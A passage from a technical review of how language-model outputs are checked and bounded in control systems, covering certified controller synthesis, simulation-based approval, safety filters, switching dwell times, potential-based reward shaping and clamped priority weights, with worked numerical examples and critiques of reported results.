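3. Software simulates the loop from 50 random starting points and measures settling time and overshoot, which is how far the plant swings past its target.
4. If a result misses its specification, the language model revises the specifications and the solver runs again, up to ten times in all.
5. The system writes the controller as Python code.

The solver works with matrix inequalities. To make the plant settle fast enough, it looks for a K and a positive definite matrix P that satisfy

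(A + BK)P + P(A + BK)ᵀ + 2αP ≺ 0

where ≺ 0 means that every eigenvalue of the matrix on the left is negative. Any solution comes with a Lyapunov function, V = xᵀP⁻¹x, and places every pole to the left of −α. S2C sets α to 3.9 divided by the desired settling time, because a deviation that shrinks at that rate is down to about 2% (e⁻³·⁹) by then. Another inequality certifies a number γ. If the plant starts at its target, the energy of its response to a disturbance (the squared size of the response, added up over time) cannot exceed γ² times the energy of the disturbance.

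One of the test plants, NN1, is unstable without a controller. The request specified four properties, including an overshoot below 10% as a high priority.

| Property | Requested | First design | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real part of slowest pole | Below −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Certified disturbance bound γ | Below 20 | 14.64 | 18.00 |
| Settling time | 16 s, within 2 s | 18.6 s | 15.9 s |
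| Overshoot | Below 10% | 93.9% | 34.2% |

The final controller is stable and has a valid disturbance bound, but its overshoot is more than three times the limit. Neither inequality restricts overshoot, so the solver did not account for it. Two of the final poles have imaginary parts of ±0.594, which make the plant swing as it settles. GPT-5 identified the problem in the last round and recommended either accepting the design or changing the method.

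S2C's headline results do not reflect this failure. Li and colleagues report that all 14 test plants converged within six rounds, but convergence requires meeting only the specifications that the system enforces, so NN1 counts as a success.

The NN1 log also shows why engineers should recalculate the poles after the solver finishes. In the first three rounds, the slowest pole was at −0.21, −0.16 and −0.17, although the inequality should have kept it below −0.244. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

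A certificate can also be correct for the wrong specification. S2C instructs the language model to interpret "fast" as a settling time of two to three seconds, which would make no sense for a building. It also lets the model relax specifications by 20–40% in late rounds. A controller can then meet the relaxed specifications but not the user's request, so the last check should use the original request.

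The solver limits the harm from a weak language model, because the model can't write an unstable K directly. With weaker models, S2C still stabilised more than 85% of the plants. When Llama 4 Maverick revised the specifications, fixed rules had to replace its answer 35% of the time. But the proof assumes that the plant is exactly linear, that sensors measure every part of its state and that actuators have no limits, so the guarantee no longer holds if a controller demands more power than a motor can supply.

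### Approval by simulation

An overlapping group built simulation into the approval of each change. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, had a language model tune the controller for a machine that moves a long sheet of flexible material over rollers. The controller has to hold the tension steady, because variations can wrinkle or damage the material. Software tries each change in a simulator first and approves it only if it meets three criteria:

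- **Limits.** Every motor command, and the speed at which it changes, stays within a permitted range.
- **Improvement.** A combined score for tracking error, overshoot and settling time is better than the current controller's.
- **Robustness.** The largest deviation stays within a tolerance even when the model's physical parameters are wrong by up to a set amount.

One weakness of the improvement criterion is that it adds the squares of the three measurements even though they are in different units (newtons, percent and seconds). The controller the system selected had a tracking error of 0.38 N, an overshoot of 16.31% and a settling time of 1.62 seconds. If overshoot enters the score in percent, reducing it to 14% would outweigh a rise in tracking error to 8 N. The robustness criterion might still reject such a change, depending on its tolerance.

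Rollback is less developed than approval. The paper mentions "automatic rollback preparation", and the system stores settings that have worked, but the published procedure has no step for restoring the old settings if an approved change makes the machine perform worse. If adjustments fail to correct a decline in performance, the system alerts maintenance staff and keeps the current controller.

The reported tests ran entirely in simulation, although the abstract refers to a lab-scale machine. Testing on hardware is future work. A second simulated model with different parameters stood in for the real machine, with friction set to 15, for example, instead of the 10 in the model used for approval.

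The selected controller's error was 0.38 N in the model used to tune it and 2.36 N on the stand-in for the real machine. Two rounds of adjustment reduced the error to 1.04 N, compared with 1.62 N for a conventional predictive controller. In a test with a sudden increase in speed, three rounds reduced the tension error from 1.67 to 0.29 N. These results suggest that the language model can correct for an inaccurate simulator. They show little about how well the criteria stop dangerous changes, because the paper does not report how many proposals failed them.

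### Stable steering loops that still leave the path

In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) had language models write the 253 weights of a small neural network that steers a tractor. The original network had been trained with PPO for a machine with much faster steering. The new tractor's wheels start to respond 0.45 seconds after a command and then turn gradually. In simulation with the original network, the tractor strayed more than two metres off course on 352 of 512 test paths.

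Claude Fable 5.1 first tried ten separate times to repair the network without simulation. In all ten replies, it attributed the tractor's weaving to the wheels lagging behind the commanded angle. Only two of the repairs removed every failure, and three scored worse than the original network.

Oksanen then calculated the poles of each loop for small deviations from a straight line. Two of the ten repaired loops were unstable. The other eight passed the pole test, but six of those still failed on at least 21 paths each. The damping ratio, a margin of stability calculated from the poles that shows how quickly swings die out, was much more informative than a simple pass or fail. Repairs with more damping almost always had fewer failures, with a rank correlation of −0.98.

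Simulated feedback made the method far more reliable. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra could each try up to 25 versions on 64 practice paths. Each model repaired the old network in one session and wrote a new network from all-zero weights in another. All four final controllers had stable linearised loops. Three completed all 512 unseen paths, and the fourth, Fable's repaired network, failed on one path.

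The failure is consistent with the pole test, which left out the limits on steering angle and speed and applied only to small deviations from straight driving. The test paths had curves with radii as small as 5.4 metres and abrupt changes from one curve to the next.

All four controllers also steered the real tractor during a 51-minute run without intervention, but simulation had not predicted which would do best. In simulation, the network that Fable wrote from scratch had matched pure pursuit, a standard steering method, with an average error of about 7 cm. In the field, its error was 27.8 cm, compared with 18.5 cm for pure pursuit. Fable's repair was the only one of the four controllers to fail a simulated path, but it had the smallest field error of the four, at 19.8 cm.

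Each controller drove only two lanes, so this ranking is uncertain. But all the controllers drifted sideways on the sloping field. The simulated tractor model had no side slope, so adding more random paths would not have revealed the drift.

### A more accurate policy that breaks a requirement

Gross also had language models write network weights, but for small decision problems that software can check completely. In one, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to deliver two passengers without running out of fuel. The safety requirement is

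P≥1(¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs done = 2)

The taxi must complete both jobs and, until then, never have fewer than four units of fuel while carrying a passenger. Gross tested this requirement in six runs with two language models. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a network that chose an optimal action in 37.9% of states, yet model checking showed that the network met the requirement with probability 1.

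DeepSeek was then shown the states where its network had chosen badly. Its repair raised accuracy to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Accuracy counts every state equally, including states that the taxi never reaches. Correcting thousands of those does not help if the repair introduces one wrong action on the taxi's route. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the probability returned to 1.

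Simulation would have revealed this fault too, since a probability of 0 means practically every run fails. Model checking has a clearer advantage when failures are rare.

The result of a check covers only the question that the engineer asks. Gross took six networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and checked the same networks on three jobs. Four still succeeded every time, but the other two never completed the third job. The first check missed these failures because the two-job model ended before the states where they occurred.

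### Switching between stable controllers

A supervisor that changes a controller's settings can make the plant unstable even if every setting passes its own check. Let x and y be the deviations of temperature and humidity from their targets. Controller A corrects humidity but temporarily disturbs temperature, while controller B does the reverse:

A: new x = 0.5x + 2y, new y = 0.5y

B: new x = 0.5x, new y = 2x + 0.5y

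Both controllers have poles of 0.5, so each is stable on its own. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, controller A raises the temperature deviation to 2 and keeps it there for another step. The deviation then falls to 1.5, 1 and 0.625, and on towards zero. If the supervisor alternates between the controllers at every step, the deviations (x, y) become (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.13) and (4.5, 19.1). The supervisor switches before the disturbance from one controller has died away, and the next controller amplifies it.

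The usual remedy is a dwell time, which is a minimum period between switches. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives the condition

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

In the standard reading, a deviation after n steps is at most κρⁿ times its original size. The values κ = 4 and ρ = 0.75 fit the example, so τ must be more than 4.8. If each controller stays in place for at least five steps, the larger of the two deviations shrinks by at least about a third before each switch.

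According to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), Hespanha and Morse established in 1999 that switching between stable modes with a common margin is safe if it is slow enough on average, even if a few switches are quick. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and there is no general formula for the required time between switches. In an example from *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), the threshold is 1.30 seconds, and any delay in the loop raises it.

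Whether switching is slow enough depends on the plant. A decision every 15 minutes could be too frequent for a building that takes hours to settle. Software can enforce a dwell time by ignoring early requests to switch, though a bad setting then stays in place longer. Another solution is to find one Lyapunov function that decreases under every controller, because it then keeps decreasing however often the supervisor switches.

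### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A safety filter checks each command while the plant is running. Engineers define the safe set with a function h(x) that is zero or positive in permitted states and negative elsewhere. If a suitable command exists in every safe state, h is a control barrier function. Du and Chan give the general form of the filter. In its simplest version, it chooses the command u that solves

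minimise (u − u_proposed)²

subject to ḣ ≥ −a × h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and a is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, the plant may approach it quickly. Closer in, the permitted speed falls, and at the boundary it is zero.

Suppose a room must not exceed 25 °C. Let u be the rate of warming in degrees per hour, with negative values for cooling, so that ẋ = u. The safe set is h(x) = 25 − x, and a is 0.5. Since ḣ = −u, the constraint becomes

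u ≤ 0.5 × (25 − x)

The room is at 21 °C, and a language model returns a setpoint of 31 instead of 21. The controller commands warming by 5 degrees per hour. The filter permits at most 0.5 × (25 − 21) = 2, so it reduces the command to 2. At 24 °C it permits only 0.5. The room approaches 25 °C but never exceeds it. This is safe but four degrees too warm, because the filter has no information about the temperature the occupants wanted.

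The guarantee depends on an accurate plant model. If the model leaves out sunshine that adds one degree per hour, the room can reach 27 °C before the filter commands enough cooling to stop it. The guarantee also depends on an accurate estimate of the plant's state, because a thermometer that reads two degrees too low lets the room reach 27 °C as well. The equipment must also be able to carry out the filter's commands. With a heater and no cooling, the filter could not stop the sun from warming the room past its limit.

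The safe set also has to match what people mean by safe. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that if a generative model's barrier function is wrong, the formal guarantee can hold while the intended safety property fails, and reports seeing this in its preliminary experiments.

This is a serious problem if the language model supplies the safe set. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a robot whose language model turns spoken or written instructions into safety constraints, which a predictive filter then enforces. The approach worked across a range of simulated and physical tests. It lets a robot follow restrictions its designers did not anticipate, but the filter can only enforce the constraints it receives.

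If the language model writes 35 instead of 25 in the room example, the filter permits up to 7 degrees of warming per hour at 21 °C, so the command of 5 passes unchanged and the room continues to 31 °C. A reversed sign is worse because the filter would turn a harmless command of zero into a command to heat. With h(x) = x − 25, it treats every temperature below 25 °C as unsafe and requires at least 2 degrees of warming per hour at 21 °C.

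How a language model writes a barrier function may matter less than the limit it uses. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model wrote several barrier functions for the same fixed lane-keeping requirement, and a simulated car followed the same path with each.

Software can also test a proposed function. *BarrierBench* (2025) has language models write a related kind of certificate, B(x), which must be zero or negative wherever the system can start, positive in every unsafe state, and meet a further condition on how the system moves. When a proposal fails, the model receives a list of the failed conditions and the number of counterexamples, and tries again. These tests rely on the unsafe states they are given, so they can reject a faulty formula for a limit of 35 °C but can't detect that the limit should have been 25 °C.

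## Designs that limit what a wrong output can do

A check can stop only the bad outputs it detects. Engineers can also give the language model a role in which even an undetected bad output does little harm. For example, the model can score an agent's progress without changing the agent's goal, set priorities for an optimiser that enforces its own limits, or offer hints that a learning agent can ignore.

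### Bonuses that cancel out

In potential-based shaping, the model scores states. The potential Φ(s) is a number for how promising state s is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses are

step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The scores for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps it is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best however wrong the scores are. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999.

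Suppose Φ is 0.5 when an agent holds a key and 0 when it doesn't, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Picking up the key adds 0.495 to the agent's reward. Dropping it on the next step subtracts 0.5, or 0.495 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the cycle. If the model reverses the two values, picking up the key subtracts 0.5, but the best policy is still to fetch the key and open the door.

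Without this cancellation, even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which path the agent prefers, as Wang and colleagues point out.

### Wrong scores can still slow learning

The proof concerns the best policy, but the agent still has to find that policy. If the goal is 20 steps away and the potential falls by 0.04 with each step towards it, every correct step reduces the agent's reward by about 0.04. Until the agent reaches the goal by chance, it has only these misleading bonuses to learn from, so it will tend to move away from the goal.

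In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) measured the effect with deliberately wrong scores. In their system, a vision-language model compares two images of a robot's workspace and picks the one closer to the goal. A small network learns a score from many such choices, and that score serves as the potential. They replaced the model with a program that picked the wrong image at a set rate and the right one otherwise. They then trained a simulated robot arm to open a door, with 20 runs at each error rate.

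Labels that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning. With mostly wrong labels, the robot tended to do worse at first than a robot trained without shaping. But it learned the real task even when every label was wrong, and eventually did better than the unshaped robot. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading bonuses may have made it explore more. That benefit may not carry over to other tasks, and slow early learning is a bigger problem when training time is short.

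The same experiments show why cancellation matters. The small vision-language models were right between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task, and one of them chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. When the researchers added the learned score directly to the reward, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison. When they used the score as a potential instead, it sped up learning on all five. It still helped slightly on two further tasks, where the labels were no better than chance.

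Even a sensible potential may help less than expected. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and its other rewards. Adding a constant to every state's potential can help. With γ at 0.99, adding 1 lowers every bonus by 0.01, which can make a small positive bonus negative without changing how the states rank.

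### When the guarantee holds

**Episodes must end with a potential of zero.** *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) tests the theory on a three-state problem. Two moves forward reach the goal and earn a reward of 1, while staying gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With γ at 0.9, going straight to the goal has a discounted return of 0.9. It remained the best policy under all four potentials tested, including one with values 10 to 20 times the reward.

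A different potential would have changed the result. If the goal state had a potential of −3, then, leaving out the constant −Φ(s₀), reaching the goal would be worth 0.9 + 0.81 × (−3) = −1.53 and staying at the start forever would be worth −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1. The agent would therefore do better by never finishing. Setting the final potential to zero prevents this. Hounwanou and colleagues apparently did not do so in every test, because they report a value of 0.71 when every state scores 1. That value equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, where 0.81 is the leftover potential at the goal.

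**The score added on arrival must equal the score subtracted on departure.** If a language model scores a state at 0.8 when the agent arrives and 0.3 when it leaves, the agent keeps the difference of 0.5. Random differences may average out, but a consistent difference gives the agent a reason to return. Software can prevent this by storing the first score and reusing it.

The same rule reconciles two statements about potentials that change during training. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy. The extended guarantee holds if each state is scored using the potential at the time the agent reached it. Müller and Kudenko also recalculate the bonuses in their stored experience after each update.

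**The score must not depend on a subgoal that changes midway.** In Hounwanou and colleagues' framework, a language model divides a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress towards the current one from 0 to 1. The published algorithm uses the current subgoal for both terms of F. If the agent finishes a subgoal with a score of 1 and starts the next with a score of 0, the 1 it earned is never subtracted, so the agent keeps it. This could become a real incentive if a new plan repeats an old subgoal. The published proof does not cover the algorithm as written, but scoring s′ against the next subgoal would restore the cancellation.

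Hounwanou and colleagues turned shaping off in the framework's only training experiment because scoring every step with a language model on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks. Given only subgoals, the agent completed a key-and-door task 9.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for PPO alone. Each method had only three short runs, so the difference could easily be chance. The agent never advanced past its first subgoal, because the model wrote instructions such as "Turn left to face the wall" while the software checked for phrases such as "unlock the door".

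Shaping with a potential function also preserves only the policy that is best under the ordinary reward. If a language model wrote that reward with a reversed sign, shaping would preserve the wrong policy.

### Setting priorities within fixed limits

Wadayama (2026), in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, gave a language model influence over a running optimiser. The simulated system divides transmission power among eight radio channels, each of which can carry at most 2 bits per symbol. A conventional optimiser repeatedly adjusts the power to maximise

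w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + w₈I₈

where I is the information a channel carries and w is its weight. The language model reads the state of the channels and an instruction from the operator, such as "Prioritize channels 7 and 8". It returns eight weights and, if it wants to change it, a cap on total power. It never sets the power of a channel.

The main protection is a projection, a calculation that moves an invalid allocation back within the limit. If the optimiser's next step would use 50 units of power and the cap is 40, the software multiplies every channel's power by 0.8. Like a safety filter, the projection enforces the limit without checking whether the weights make sense.

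Several steps process the model's answer before the optimiser uses it:

1. **Clamping** forces values into a permitted range. Negative weights become zero, and the power cap must stay between a fixed minimum and maximum.
2. **Normalisation** divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. If all of them are zero, each channel gets one eighth.
3. **Smoothing** moves the weights and the cap only part of the way to the new values.
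4. **Fallback** keeps the last valid values if the connection fails, the answer is unreadable or it has the wrong number of weights.

Clamping can hide an error while reducing it. In the satellite system, clamping would have turned a negative outage weight into zero. The agent would no longer have earned a reward for causing outages, but it would not have avoided them either, and nobody would have learned of the mistake. Normalisation doesn't limit imbalance, since weights of 99 and 1 become 0.99 and 0.01.

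Two other details make errors easier to undo. Each call starts without the earlier conversation, so a false statement in one answer can't carry over as a remembered fact. The optimiser also keeps a little power on every channel, because a channel with no power would give it no signal that adding some would help, and a mistaken shutdown would be permanent.

### Smoothing delays good changes too

The smoothing rule is

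new weight = (1 − β) × old weight + β × proposed weight

with β at 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose a channel has a weight of 0.125 and the model wrongly proposes 0.9. The weight rises to 0.51 instead of 0.9. If the next three answers are correct, it falls to 0.32, 0.22 and 0.17.

If 0.9 is instead correct because conditions have changed, the weight still rises only to 0.51 on the first call, then to 0.71, 0.80 and 0.85 on the next three. The formula cannot distinguish a correct 0.9 from a wrong one. With β at 0.1, a single wrong answer would move the weight only a tenth of the way, but a correct change would need 22 calls instead of four to get 90% of the way. At either setting, an error that the model repeats at every call eventually moves the weight all the way to the wrong value.

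Smoothing did not prevent useful adaptation in Wadayama's test. The operator asked for all channels to carry equal amounts of information. Halfway through, the simulator reversed the channels' strengths, so the strongest became the weakest. The model was next called ten steps later, and it began shifting weight to the newly weak channels. At the end, the gap between the best and worst channels was 0.22 bits, compared with 0.55 bits with equal weights.

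This result shows the model could follow an instruction. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because Wadayama did not insert bad answers or remove the safeguards one at a time. The comparison also favours the language model, since equal weights maximise the total and were not meant to equalise the channels. A simple rule that gave weak channels more weight might have performed just as well.

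In another of the experiments, the operator asked the model to shut down the three weakest channels. The model set their weights to zero, so they carried almost nothing, and total information fell from about 13.8 to 11 bits. A model that wrongly treated those channels as unused could cause the same loss with a valid answer that stayed within the power limit.

Changing weights is probably less dangerous for Wadayama's optimiser than for the satellite system, where even throttled changes did badly. The optimiser calculates its next step directly from the current weights, so it has no learned value estimate that could become outdated.

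### Hints that an agent can learn to ignore

A learning agent can also receive a language model's output as one more observation. The reward stays the same, and the agent learns from experience whether following the model's suggestions leads to more reward. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) tested this in a grid world. A language model suggested an action every five steps, and the PPO agent received the suggestion along with its usual observation.

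In a check of 30 of the model's hints, 73% matched the best action. On the hardest task, the success rate was 17.2% without hints, 29.5% with the model's hints and 42.1% with perfect hints, so the model's hints gave about half the improvement that perfect hints gave. On a medium task, the corresponding rates were 74.2%, 75.0% and 96.4%, so the model's hints gave almost no improvement.

Bad advice from language models has had mixed effects in other systems. *CAMEL* (2025) uses policies written by a language model to restrict which actions an agent tries during training. For a two-legged walking robot, the model failed to write a useful policy, but the agent performed about as well as it did without the model's help. In *MIRA*, a 2026 system unrelated to the reward editor of the same name, a plausible but wrong suggestion lowered performance. The suggestion was based on the agent still looking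 for a key that it had probably already found, and it advised against the action the agent needed next.

An agent can learn to ignore hints only if it encounters their faults during training. If the hints are useless from the start, the agent gains nothing by following them. Hints that are reliable in training but wrong later are more dangerous because the agent has learned to depend on them.

### The HCRMP driving study

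Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *HCRMP*, applied the idea to a simulated car. Their argument is that a language model should advise the driving agent and not control it or write its reward. PPO trains the agent, which sets the steering, throttle and brakes itself. The system has three modules:

- **Augmented Semantic Representation** adds the language model's description of the scene to the agent's observations. Four numbers describe the road situation and nine describe important road users nearby. The agent also receives camera images, the road layout, the car's own motion and the planned route.
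- **Contextual Stability Anchor** has the language model weigh safety, efficiency and comfort against one another. Software first finds the three most relevant passages in a collection of traffic rules and standards and adds them to the prompt. This reduced the variance of the weights by 54.67% in complex situations such as roadworks.
- **Semantic Cache** covers late or missing answers. It finds the most similar past situation and reuses the weights from it.

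The scene description is a hint that the agent can ignore, but the agent can't ignore a bad set of weights, because the weights determine what it learns. A separate critic for each objective estimates an advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. The software multiplies each advantage by its weight and adds the results. Suppose braking for a pedestrian has an advantage of +2 for safety, −1 for efficiency and −0.5 for comfort. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 0.85 and PPO makes braking more likely. With weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the total is −0.6 and PPO makes braking less likely.

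The researchers compared HCRMP with several systems in the driving simulator CARLA, including PPO alone and AutoReward, in which a language model writes the reward and revises it after training. The table gives success rates in light, medium and heavy traffic, with five revisions for AutoReward.

| Situation | PPO | AutoReward | HCRMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 80 / 69 / 62% | 85 / 76 / 70% | 99 / 93 / 87% |
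| Merging | 89 / 75 / 68% | 94 / 85 / 71% | 97 / 92 / 86% |
| Hidden pedestrian | not reported | 70 / 31 / 24% | 73 / 67 / 61% |
| "Trilemma" hazard | not reported | 60 / 58 / 32% | 75 / 69 / 64% |

HCRMP did best in every row, and its lead over AutoReward was largest in heavy traffic. The paper's headline success rate of "up to 80.3%" is the average of HCRMP's 12 results. The "11.4%" reduction in collisions means that HCRMP's collision rate in the two dangerous situations was 11.4 percentage points lower than that of another system, VLM-RL. HCRMP still collided in about 32% of those episodes. One pair of figures looks wrong, since a 75% success rate and a 28% collision rate add up to more than 100%.

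Chen and colleagues then removed modules in the trilemma situation with medium traffic. Success was 40% without the scene description and 48% with fixed, equal weights. The full system scored 69% in the main experiment, so both kinds of output seem to have helped. But the comparison table omits the full system and includes a version labelled only "with ASR" (the scene description), which scored 54%. Chen and colleagues also attribute the 48% result to unstable weight adjustments, although fixed weights can't fluctuate.

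None of these experiments inserted wrong hints at a known rate. HCRMP may have done well because the hints were mostly good, because the agent ignored bad ones, or because three separate critics suit the task. Researchers could separate these explanations by corrupting a set share of the hints, as Müller and Kudenko did with their labels, and measuring how quickly collisions increase. They would need to do this during training and after it.

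### What the 57.95% figure counts

HCRMP starts from the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro has a "non-hallucination rate" of only 57.95% on driving tasks. This figure is the unweighted average of its scores on five tasks: identifying hazards, recognising road types, understanding road signs, choosing how to steer, and choosing a speed. The scores range from 29.88% to 82.22%. The main text does not define a hallucinated answer and refers readers to an appendix.

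The paper cites *STI-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) beside the model's name, but the 57.95% figure is not among that benchmark's results. The benchmark has more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions about distances, speeds, positions and movements in videos, and none about hazards or driving decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 41.4% correctly overall and 48.7% on outdoor scenes, where guessing would score 20%.

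STI-Bench also counts wrong answers without separating inventions from other errors. In one example, Gemini was asked to estimate a camera's speed. It assumed that the camera was circling at a radius of 0.75 metres, calculated about 0.235 metres per second and chose 0.23, which was wrong. The assumed radius was arguably an invention, but a small measurement error would have lost the same mark.

The 57.95% is therefore best read as an average score for one 2025 model on five tasks. It can't be used as the error rate of a current model or as the share of wrong hints that HCRMP's agent received while driving.

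### The price of a smaller role

Each of these designs also restricts correct outputs. A language model that only supplies a potential can't change the agent's goal, even if its output correctly ranks avoiding outages above speed in an emergency. In the power system, the optimiser will not exceed the maximum cap even when a temporary overload would be justified. An agent that has learned to ignore unreliable hints may also ignore a correct warning about a hidden pedestrian.

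In Jain and Grossmann's results, hints lost most of their benefit on the hardest task when they came every ten steps instead of every five. Success fell from 29.5% to 18.9%, compared with 17.2% without any hints.

Engineers can choose the limits by comparing the worst error the plant can tolerate with the largest correction it may need. If a heating supervisor can move the setpoint only 1 °C from 21 °C, a hallucination can't make the office very uncomfortable, but the supervisor also can't lower the setpoint to 17 °C when everyone has gone home. Limits can also differ by direction. If too little power is the safer mistake, a system could cut power immediately but increase it gradually.
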